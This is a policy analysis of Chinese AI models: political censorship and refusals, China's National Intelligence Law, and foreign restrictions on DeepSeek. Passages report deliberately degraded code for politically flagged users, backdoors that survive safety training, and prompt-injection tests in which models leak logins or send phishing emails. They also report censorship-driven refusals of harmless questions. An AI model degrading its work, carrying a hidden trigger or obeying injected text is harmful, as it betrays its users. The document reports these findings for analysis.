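US models also refuse some of them, but much less often. The 22.9 percent in the table above mostly concerns requests about organising people in China. Meta's Oversight Board found a similar pattern when it asked ten models, including DeepSeek's, to write political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that, on average, they refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any requests.

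US models can also pick up Beijing's views from their training data. Waight and colleagues asked US models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus. These results are not evidence that Beijing has any arrangement with US developers.

Some refusals that look like censorship result from ordinary safety training. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics. Many of the prompts were requests for something harmful that happened to involve China.

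Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. This difference could easily be due to chance, because one at least as large appeared in 24 percent of the possible ways of reassigning the labels "Chinese" and "non-Chinese" among the models. It also vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. There is therefore no reliable evidence that Chinese models are stricter about political harm in general, although they do behave differently on politics in China.

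### The cost in wrong and missing facts

Information controls make some Chinese models less accurate on Chinese politics. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers to Pan and Xu's questions were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the US models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Models that refused more often weren't always less accurate. Baichuan's model refused most often, but only about 8 percent of its answers were completely inaccurate.

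Information controls can distort a model's practical advice. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, DeepSeek's model supported suppressing parents who protested about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province and justified restricting press coverage. A health official who followed that advice might not learn of later poisonings.

There is little sign that the problem extends to facts in general. In Spörer's test of 20 models on company annual reports, Kimi K2.6 came third for accuracy, at 83.5 percent, and had the second-lowest rate of unsupported claims, at 0.13 percent. In the image study, the Chinese models omitted or misstated expected facts slightly less often than the Western ones.

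*Refusal Steering* (2025) found that Chinese models often gave balanced answers once researchers suppressed their refusals without retraining them. The models therefore still contain at least some of the facts missing from their usual answers.

### Refusals on harmless questions

Information controls rarely affect answers to ordinary questions, but the resulting refusals can be absurd. Eight Chinese models refused to answer Spörer's financial questions in 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08 percent), and no other model refused any. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. GLM-5 refused to discuss the fashion company Ralph Lauren, apparently because its report mentions disruption from the Hong Kong protests.

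The rate is somewhat too low because it excludes 20 of the benchmark's 2,967 questions (0.7 percent), which Moonshot's own API blocked. Six of the 20 were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing political. Three of the other Chinese models were tested only through outside services that might have bypassed similar filters.

Refusals are also concentrated among certain users, which an average doesn't show. An analyst who covers Kweichow Moutai would encounter them regularly, while most other analysts would never see one. Travellers can encounter them too. DeepSeek's model refused Pan and Xu's request for advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

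### Does control make unrelated work worse?

The main evidence that it does comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The US security company gave R1 fifty programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. CrowdStrike used the downloaded weights, so no filter was involved. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time without any such details, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

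With five attempts at each task, that is a rise from about 48 to 68 flawed programs in 250. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details, so one or two could easily show a rise of that size by chance. It also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, which are harder to dismiss. But Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, points out that the company didn't publish comparable figures for other models. Without them, it is hard to know whether Chinese political training causes these effects.

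CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write unsafe code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave a certain way in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. R1 might have learned to associate Falun Gong with something bad and then done worse work for it. This explanation is a guess, and the test covers a model from January 2025. Someone would need to repeat the test on a current Chinese model, and report full results for US models, before anyone could treat unsafe code as a general effect of censorship.

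R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time. It often planned the program in detail before refusing, which wasted computing power and the user's time.

Removing the censorship from DeepSeek's R1 doesn't seem to make it better at mathematics or reasoning. Perplexity, a US search company, retrained the model in early 2025 to answer questions on topics censored in China, and reported that its scores in both areas barely changed. If political training had been suppressing those abilities, the scores might have risen. However, retraining can't show how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek had never censored it, or had spent the staff time on something else.

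### Can a reasoning model keep to an official line?

There is a plausible argument that political control will eventually conflict with AGI. A simple chatbot can comply by refusing to discuss a list of topics. But a model that reasons well can infer forbidden conclusions from permitted facts, and an agent on a long task will encounter sensitive material that the list doesn't cover. Training a model to disregard such conclusions might also teach it to sometimes disregard evidence, which would be a problem in a system meant to do science. If so, Beijing would have to choose between allowing more candid models and accepting less capable ones.

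R1's behaviour offers some support for this. It planned code that it then refused to write, and reasoned about topics that its answers left out. Hiding a model's conclusions from users is harder when they can read its reasoning.

The counterargument is that developers only have to control what the model tells people, and that training has achieved this so far. In 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* judged that China had found "a functional balance between content control and quality of output". Chinese models have since become far more capable but not noticeably more candid. In the image study, Alibaba's newest model followed the official line most often, although the researchers had switched off its reasoning.

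This reply is more convincing for single questions than for long tasks. R1 can skip its reasoning when a prompt is obviously about Tiananmen Square, but that won't work if a sensitive conclusion emerges halfway through a week of research on local government debt. None of these audits tested such a task. So far, political control hasn't prevented Chinese developers from building strong reasoning models, but it may hinder them more as those models work independently for longer.

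Information controls could also harm the Chinese state. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments tolerate some criticism because they learn from it about corruption and failed policies. A model that refuses to help people write complaints deprives officials of that information.

Developers can partly avoid the conflict because the rules on public services exempt models they use only internally. Training on approved answers comes late in a model's development, so a laboratory could keep an earlier copy for its own research and release only the controlled version. Outsiders don't know whether any laboratory does this.

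## What does the National Intelligence Law require of an AI company?

The National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation in China, including AI companies, to help with state intelligence work. It doesn't define that work or set clear limits on the help. Most outside lawyers and analysts who have studied the law think a company in China couldn't refuse a direct request, but they disagree about how much this depends on the law. The security services were already using other ways to get what they wanted well before the law took effect in 2017.

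### How the law came about

From 2014 to 2016, under Xi Jinping, China adopted laws on counter-espionage, national security, counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and foreign non-profits. The legislature then published a draft of the National Intelligence Law on 16 May 2017, allowed three and a half weeks of public discussion, and passed the law on 27 June. It took effect the next day. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) calls the process secretive "even by Chinese standards".

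The National Intelligence Law was the first to officially authorise China's intelligence work, but much of it put existing practice into writing, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. Before the law, Yahoo had already given the authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005.

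The May draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text has only "organizations" and citizens. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, treats the change as a concession to critics but doubts that it gives foreign businesses much relief. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), reads "organizations" as a catch-all. The firm's reading is more natural, since a company is an organization. The legislature revised the law in 2018 but kept the duty to help.

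### What the articles require

The table summarises the most important articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017).

| Article | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Organisations and citizens must support intelligence work in accordance with law, and keep its secrets | What counts as support, and which laws limit it |
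| 10 | Agencies may use the methods they need, in China and abroad | Which methods are off limits |
| 11 | Agencies collect information on foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security or interests | Whether this is the whole of intelligence work or one part |
| 14 | Agencies may call on organisations and citizens for necessary help | On what grounds anyone may refuse |
| 16 | Officers with the right papers may enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files | Whether a model's weights count as files |
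| 17 | Officers may requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and must return them and pay | Whether this covers a data centre's chips |
| 28 | People who obstruct intelligence work face discipline at work, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution | Whether failing to help is obstruction |

Article 7 creates a duty to cooperate with intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies invoke it. The verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "demand", as Tanner translates it, or "request", as the Government of Canada does. The law's penalties apply to individuals, and it sets no fine for a company that refuses to cooperate.

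The law never defines "intelligence". Article 2 ties it to Xi's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which extends to the economy, technology and culture. Article 11 suggests a narrower meaning, mainly information about spies, terrorists and others who work with foreigners against China. But rules issued in December 2017 under the Counter-Espionage Law also treat "fabricating or distorting facts" in ways that endanger state security as an espionage-related offence, so even threats with foreign links can include a very broad range of conduct.

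The phrase "in accordance with law" is just as uncertain. It could mean that a company has to help only when the request complies with every other Chinese law, including the privacy law. Articles 8 and 19 support that reading, because they require the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests and not to leak trade secrets. To enforce these limits, a company can report abuses under Article 27, but the law provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it.

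### Could a company refuse?

Tanner argues that the 2017 National Intelligence Law shifted people's duties from defence to offence. The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law mainly obliged them to prevent spying against China, while the 2017 law obliges them to help China's agencies gather intelligence. The 2017 law does not explicitly allow a company or person to decline.

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University disagrees, arguing that Article 7 doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be "defensive in nature" (quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*). Article 10 makes this harder to believe, because it allows operations abroad without limiting them to defence.

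Jeremy Daum, of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, made a better case for a narrow reading in 2024. He thinks it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The law punishes only obstruction, and Article 11, which he considers the best guide to what "intelligence" means, concerns threats with foreign links. His reading fits Article 7 better than it fits Article 14, which plainly calls for some active help. But Daum thinks the text matters less than people suppose, because a company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services whatever the law required.

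The most detailed defence of the companies came from Huawei's lawyers. In May 2018 Huawei gave the US telecoms regulator a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Two of its claims matter most for AI companies:

- no Chinese law lets the authorities make a company install a backdoor, meaning hidden access to its product;
- Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China are beyond the intelligence law's territorial jurisdiction.

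The London law firm Clifford Chance reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion and said that it "provides a sound analysis", but added that Clifford Chance was not authorised to advise on Chinese law (Yang, 2019, *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*). Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* objects to Huawei's description of such advice as independent, and notes that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary.

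Zhong Lun is right that the law doesn't mention backdoors, and the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers of network products from installing malicious programs. But a duty to give "necessary" help can cover things the legislature didn't list. Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, told Yang that the backdoor argument was "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei had to cooperate.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote more than ten pages on the opinion and found it unconvincing. His most important objection is that the government can pressure companies in many ways besides prosecution, and that China is a Leninist state that recognises no limits to its power (quoted in *Huawei*, an online article that reproduces part of his blog). This objection would hold even if Zhong Lun had read every article correctly. The headline of Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*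 summarises his conclusion as being that China can still force Huawei to build a backdoor.

Mannheimer Swartling disputes the claim about subsidiaries. It sees three ways the law could reach a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Beijing could claim jurisdiction over the whole group, because the law has no explicit geographical limit. It could approach Chinese citizens on the subsidiary's staff, whom the law appears to cover wherever they live. Or it could tell the parent company to use its ordinary powers as owner, for instance to replace the subsidiary's managers. If a foreign company has a Chinese subsidiary, only the subsidiary would be subject to the law.

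The first of these is the weakest, because Mannheimer Swartling worked from an English translation and principles of international law, and did not try to interpret the law as a Chinese court would. The third doesn't depend on how the law is interpreted, because a parent company can nearly always give its subsidiary orders. China's government says it tells its companies to obey local law abroad.

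Tanner, Clarke and Daum therefore disagree much more about the text than about what would happen if an intelligence officer asked a company for help. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish policy brief, Carlsson (2025) also attributes the pressure on companies to custom and the party-state's power. AI companies are especially exposed to that power because they need the CAC to complete their filings and other officials to let in Nvidia chips, and some of their staff need permission to travel. Officials could punish a refusal by withholding any of these approvals, without mentioning intelligence.

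### Which other laws matter?

Three other sets of rules give officials more specific powers over an AI company's data and staff.

The Cybersecurity Law obliges "network operators" to give police and national security agencies technical help with protecting national security and investigating crimes. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) defines these operators to include anyone who owns a network or provides services through one, so the law covers any company with a public chatbot. Operators of critical infrastructure must also keep personal information and important data in China unless they pass a security assessment. NCSC's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a US counter-intelligence bulletin, summarises the law as requiring that intelligence services have access to data stored in China. This summary goes further than the law's text, which requires assistance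 but doesn't mention a permanent connection.

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is clearer about the penalties for refusal. Under Article 35, organisations must cooperate when police or national security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must first complete "strict approval formalities", which the article doesn't describe. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,500 to $75,000), and the managers responsible face smaller fines.

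Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. That maximum fine is ten times the maximum for refusing China's own security services. Either fine would be trivial for Alibaba, so losing a licence is the more serious threat.

The Counter-Espionage and State Secrets Laws mostly restrict what information people may share. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended it from state secrets and intelligence to any documents or data related to national security, without defining the terms. The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A researcher who describes a training method to a foreign colleague may not know whether it relates to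 national security or counts as a work secret.

### How do US powers compare?

US agencies can also make companies hand over data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they keep it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel communications providers to help it monitor foreigners outside the United States. The table describes Section 702 as Congress renewed it in 2024.

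| | National Intelligence Law | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a demand? | The agencies themselves | Usually a judge, though a subpoena is enough for some records | A special court approves general rules each year, but not each target |
| Can the company challenge it? | It can report abuses, but the law has no procedure for stopping a demand | Yes, in court | Yes, in the special court, usually in secret |
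| What does the public learn? | The company must keep intelligence secrets | Many companies publish how many demands they receive | The government publishes the number of targets each year |

The US powers are broad. The government reported nearly 270,000 targets under Section 702 for 2023, and it didn't need an individual warrant for any of them. A European who uses a US chatbot has little protection against this kind of surveillance and may never find out about it.

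Unlike Chinese companies, US companies can fight the government in public and sometimes win. Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for emails stored in Dublin. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act to authorize such demands. In 2016 Apple refused a court order to write software for unlocking a dead gunman's phone, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way in. Many companies and foundations have sued over national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge. Yang could find no public example of a company refusing such a request in China, except by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm told her that China had no such "litigation path".

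### Four requests to one company

Suppose the Hangzhou start-up has launched its chatbot, Heron, and an officer from the Ministry of State Security asks for help.

The officer first wants one user's conversations, which are on a server in Hangzhou. The start-up almost certainly has to hand them over, wherever the user lives. The Data Security Law covers this more precisely than the intelligence law. The start-up can't easily claim that it can't read the messages, because Heron has to process them to answer. Wang Congwei, a lawyer in Beijing, said that Huawei "cannot refuse" in such cases.

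The officer then asks for conversations that a subsidiary stores in Singapore. Zhong Lun and Mannheimer Swartling would give different answers, and Singapore's law might forbid the transfer. But who can log in to the server may matter more than either firm's opinion. If engineers in Hangzhou have access, the officer can ask them without contacting the subsidiary. If only staff in Singapore have access, the parent would have to order them to cooperate or replace them, which would be slower and harder to hide.

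Next, the officer asks about a hospital in France that has downloaded Heron's weights and runs them on its own machines. The start-up has nothing to hand over, because the hospital's conversations never reach it. Running the model locally is the best protection against a demand for data, provided that the hospital's software doesn't send information elsewhere.

The remaining risk is that someone tampers with the model before its release. The officer could ask the start-up to train Heron to write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase, and the argument over backdoors would apply here too. Such a change could be hard to find. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models to insert flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. CrowdStrike found flaws in code written by DeepSeek's R1 but doubted that the company had planted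 them deliberately.

Finally, the officer wants a copy of an unreleased model and the research behind it. The law is least clear about this request. On Daum's reading, Article 11 would hardly justify taking a general-purpose model unless the agency needed it to investigate a foreign threat. On Tanner's reading, almost any national interest would justify it, and Article 22 directs the agencies to use technology to improve their analysis. Articles 19 and 31 forbid officers to leak trade secrets, so they shouldn't pass the research to a competitor, but the start-up would have trouble finding out if they did.

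Intelligence agencies might not need to force a company to help. Article 12 lets them commission work from companies, and a start-up short of money may welcome the contract.

### Has anyone used the law on an AI company?

None of the lawyers and analysts in this debate cites a documented case of Chinese intelligence agencies invoking the law against an AI company. Much of the debate dates from 2017 to 2019, when it was mostly about Huawei's telecoms equipment.

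In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus and willingly helping its military and intelligence services, but gave no public evidence. A former ByteDance executive alleged in a US lawsuit in 2023 that a Communist Party committee at the company had viewed TikTok data on Hong Kong protesters, which ByteDance denied. Even if both allegations are true, they don't show that anyone invoked the intelligence law, because a company can help willingly without a legal order.

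The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the agencies leave AI companies alone. Article 7 requires companies to keep intelligence work secret, and under Article 29 someone who leaks it can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted. Outsiders would therefore see much the same thing whether the agencies made demands every week or never. If demands were very common, some former employees now living abroad would probably have described them, so the lack of cases is slight evidence against routine use and almost no evidence about occasional use.

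The law lets intelligence agencies ask AI companies for help, and China's political system makes it likely that the companies would cooperate. This does not prove that every Chinese AI company spies for the state. How often the agencies have asked, and for what, is unknown.

### Does the law slow research or help it?

The law probably does little directly to speed up or slow down research, though nobody has measured its effect. It requires no filing, test or approval before a company trains a model. Intelligence officers could take up researchers' time or requisition equipment, but there is no public sign that this has delayed a model.

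The secrecy laws are more likely to slow researchers down. In *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023), Daum predicted a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners. Carlsson expects Chinese companies to become less willing to hire foreigners, since the companies can be held responsible if sensitive information leaks. DeepSeek still publishes its training methods in detail, so any such effect hasn't stopped leading developers from sharing their work.

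China's intelligence agencies could also help its developers by stealing foreign research. The Government of Canada expected them to continue economic espionage despite Xi's agreements with several countries. A stolen training method could help a laboratory far more than a government subsidy. But the agencies spied abroad long before Article 10 authorised it, so the law adds little to what they obtain.

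The National Intelligence Law's clearest harm to Chinese companies is commercial. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that the law led foreign governments to scrutinise Chinese companies and citizens more closely. That scrutiny can reduce the foreign revenue that pays for research, even at a company that has never received a request under the law.

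## How does distrust of Chinese law affect Chinese AI firms abroad?

Distrust of Chinese law has closed parts of foreign governments to Chinese AI companies and probably reduces what they earn abroad, but it hasn't stopped private users from adopting their models. In the first full week of November 2026, Chinese models handled 55 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a US service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the US government had announced it was removing DeepSeek from its civilian agencies.

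Governments and customers may ban or avoid a Chinese company's service if they fear that Chinese agencies could use the law to demand their data. The company then loses users, revenue, and feedback it could have used to improve its models. DeepSeek is the best case for checking whether this happens because regulators in Europe, Asia and North America have all acted against it.

### Where do DeepSeek users' conversations go?

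DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China, as Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question*. The policy in place when the chatbot reached Europe didn't mention where the data was held, and DeepSeek added the location for European users in February 2025.

In April 2025 the US House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek's app collected chat histories, device details and the way people typed. It also cited the security firm Feroot's discovery of code on the login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company. The committee called the app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering, but conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data went through China Mobile.

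The committee also found tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, and complained that the app sent much of its data without proper encryption. These problems are separate from the intelligence law. Weak encryption exposes users to anyone able to intercept their data. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with over a million lines of chat histories and access keys, a mistake that a careless company in any country could have made. The committee's findings on data flows don't include a case in which Chinese agencies used the law to obtain an American's conversations.

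### Who has restricted DeepSeek, and why?

The table draws on Christakis, Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) and Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

| Who acted | Date | Action | Main reasons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator | January 2025 | Banned the chatbot | Privacy | Still in force in early 2026 |
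| South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | February 2025 | Blocked it on government computers | Data collection and possible leaks | No reported end |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | February 2025 | Pressed DeepSeek to suspend its service | Privacy | Ended within ten weeks |
| Berlin's privacy regulator | June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Privacy, including access by Chinese authorities | Both companies declined |
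| US Department of Homeland Security | July 2026 | Ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek and stop buying it | Chinese law, data collection, possible malware | In force |

Of these, the US order relies most clearly on Chinese law. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, argued that China's national security laws give its government wide latitude to obtain data from Chinese companies. Mullin also objected that DeepSeek collects personal information, which US chatbots do too. Agencies can ask for an exception 60 days in advance if they have a "compelling justification".

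The order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies became public only in October, and its effect was limited. The Commerce Department, the Navy, and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The order doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, although Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that it extends to federal contractors and their subcontractors.

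Regulators could have brought most of the European and South Korean privacy cases even if China had no intelligence law. Italy acted within 72 hours, and investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions. But Italy had also blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023 over privacy, so its regulator doesn't reserve such treatment for Chinese companies.

DeepSeek's experience in South Korea shows that a company can fix a privacy complaint. DeepSeek admitted its failures there, let users keep their data out of training, and stopped sending data to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance company in Beijing. It had resumed business there by the end of April 2025, although Chinese intelligence law had not changed since February. In Europe, DeepSeek caused some of its own trouble by first claiming that EU law didn't apply to it and appointing the representative it needed there only in late May. It can do much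 less about the American objection, because changing its privacy settings doesn't limit what the Chinese state can demand.

Alibaba faces a different restriction, on sales to the US military. In a July 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with some exceptions. Since 30 June 2026, US law has generally barred the Pentagon from buying directly from companies listed as Chinese military companies. From 30 June 2027 it will also bar the Pentagon from buying other suppliers' products and services that include those of listed companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The second ban could affect a defence supplier that builds software on Alibaba's free Qwen models, if officials decide that downloaded model weights count as a product.

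### Is it a transfer if users send the data themselves?

Under EU law, usually not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a chapter of special rules for transferring personal data out of Europe, and Berlin's regulator accused DeepSeek of breaking them. Christakis thinks that this is the wrong charge in most cases. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a transfer has three elements:

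- the sender is a company or other organisation that must comply with the GDPR;
- it discloses the data, or makes it available, to a separate organisation;
- that organisation is outside the European Economic Area.

When a woman in Lyon asks DeepSeek's app about her back pain, she sends her data directly to the Chinese company. The data ends up on a server in China, but legally this is not a transfer, because no organisation is exporting it.

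A travel agency in Lyon that used DeepSeek's API to answer customers' emails would be in a different position. It would be exporting their data and would have to check whether Chinese law undermined the data's protection. If encryption or other safeguards couldn't fix the problem, the agency shouldn't send the data. French regulators could fine the agency, which has an office and a bank account in France.

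When DeepSeek collects data directly, it still needs a lawful basis for using the data, must tell people what it does with it, and must keep it secure. Christakis considers the security duty especially important because of Chinese law. The risk of state access therefore matters whether or not DeepSeek collects the data itself, but when it does, regulators have to enforce the rules against a company in Hangzhou.

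But Berlin's argument may be partly right. If DeepSeek receives the woman's question and then passes it to a separate contractor in China, as it did with South Koreans' data, passing it on can itself be a transfer. DeepSeek's policy for Europeans allows for both direct collection and transfers. Whichever legal argument is right, Berlin had to ask Apple and Google to remove the app. They refused, so it stayed available.

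### What do open weights solve?

Customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines, as the French hospital does with Heron, don't have to trust the developer to resist an order from Beijing.

The largest models are hard to run this way. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and even at four bits each they take up

1.6 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 800 gigabytes

Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Many businesses therefore pay an American cloud company to run Chinese models. This also keeps the data out of China if the cloud company runs the model itself. When Spörer tested Kimi through an outside service, the service passed the questions on to Moonshot's systems.

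Other worries remain after the download. In October 2025, the US government's testers at CAISI published results for DeepSeek models that they had run locally. Christakis summarises them as follows:

| Test | DeepSeek models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests when testers used known tricks | 94–100% | 5–12% |
| Tried to leak a user's login details after reading hostile text | 37% (the most robust model) | 4% on average |
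| Sent phishing emails after reading hostile text | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (GPT-5) |

These results matter to a company that wants an AI agent to read its email, because anyone can email the company. They are evidence of weak safety training, not sabotage, and they predate DeepSeek's V4. The models also keep their political slant wherever they run.

Hidden behaviour, such as writing unsafe code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, is harder to rule out. Nobody has found a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese model, but no test can cover every possible trigger. Ordinary malware is easier to look for. The security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 files, although some altered copies uploaded by other people could run any code on the user's machine. By early 2026 there were more than 1,000 altered copies, most of them presumably harmless.

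The US order makes no exception for running DeepSeek locally. It covers outside companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", even if they run entirely in Virginia. Fear of tampering might justify that part of the ban, but fear of Chinese data requests can't.

### How widely do foreigners use Chinese models?

The answer depends on whether one counts tokens, money or visitors.

| Measure | Period | Result |
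|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 2–8 November 2026 | 55% went through Chinese models |
| US companies' spending on open models | Survey of September 2026 | 89% was on Chinese models |
| US companies' spending on all models | 2026 | 4% was on open models |
| New fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | Around early 2026 | 63% built on Chinese models |
| Visits to leading chatbots' websites | August 2025 | 93% went to US models |

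Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models. A fine-tuned model is one adapted with extra training. Christakis gives the 63 percent figure. The web figure is a RAND Corporation estimate cited in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC).

The spending figures come from a survey of 400 decision-makers at US companies, which Morning Consult conducted for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so it has a stake in how those models are perceived. Kimi received 61 percent of the spending on open models, DeepSeek 15 percent, Zhipu's GLM 11 percent and Qwen 3 percent, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The ban on DeepSeek therefore doesn't cover Kimi, the Chinese model most popular with American businesses.

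Low prices explain how open models can be popular and still earn so little. Open models had an average price of about $0.13 per million tokens, and closed ones about $0.70. Menlo reports that the open models' share rose from 11 to 19 percent over the year, which appears to be a share of tokens. If so, their share of spending should be

(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 percent

which matches the survey. Chinese open models then receive about 3.6 percent of what American companies spend on models, and their developers get only part of that. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its own product on a Chinese open model and uses Fireworks, an American company, to run it.

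Some customers have saved a lot of money by switching to Chinese models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 staff, was paying more for AI than for its employees before it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. It says its costs fell by about 95 percent, with slightly slower answers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks within days of its release and called it "snappier" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*).

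### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong argues that openness gives China an advantage that US policy largely doesn't account for. In one feedback loop, Chinese developers publish their models, other people adapt them, and developers build on the results. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by the end of 2025. One of them, a ByteDance model that describes videos, was the site's most downloaded model late that year. Open releases also help new companies attract staff, investors and customers.

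In the second loop, companies use cheap models in factories, robots and delivery networks, collect data from the results, and train better models on it. In one Guangdong factory, AI that inspects products through high-definition cameras cut repair rates by 20 percent and saved over a million yuan a year.

Small models connect the two loops because a factory can adapt a small open model without a frontier-scale computing cluster. Nvidia researchers have argued that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. Luong concludes that export controls on advanced chips slow the training of large models but do little to slow progress with small ones.

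The first loop is weaker abroad than the paper implies. If a French hospital downloads Qwen, Alibaba gets no money and sees none of the hospital's data. Alibaba learns from the hospital's use only if the hospital publishes its adapted version or reports a fault. So a company that releases open weights wins back users who avoid its own service, but it still misses most of the feedback that service would have provided.

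Foreign distrust hardly affects the second loop, because the factories are mostly in China. The main difficulty is getting factory data to the people who train models. Luong cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who described China's good data as "fragmented and scattered". The paper gives examples of useful factory AI, but doesn't measure how much factory data has improved any developer's models.

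### Did the intelligence law backfire?

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief attributes Australia's 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE in its 5G networks, Sweden's similar ban in 2020 and India's ban on TikTok to scrutiny that the law encouraged. The writer admits that Chinese espionage was reason enough for much of that scrutiny. India's ban came two weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers, a more obvious cause than a law passed three years earlier.

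For AI companies, the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960 percent while regulatory pressure was at its highest, according to Christakis, and its strongest markets outside China include Russia, Belarus and Cuba. But the app was almost unknown before January 2025, so it could have grown that fast even if the bans kept many users away, and nobody knows how many it would have had without them.

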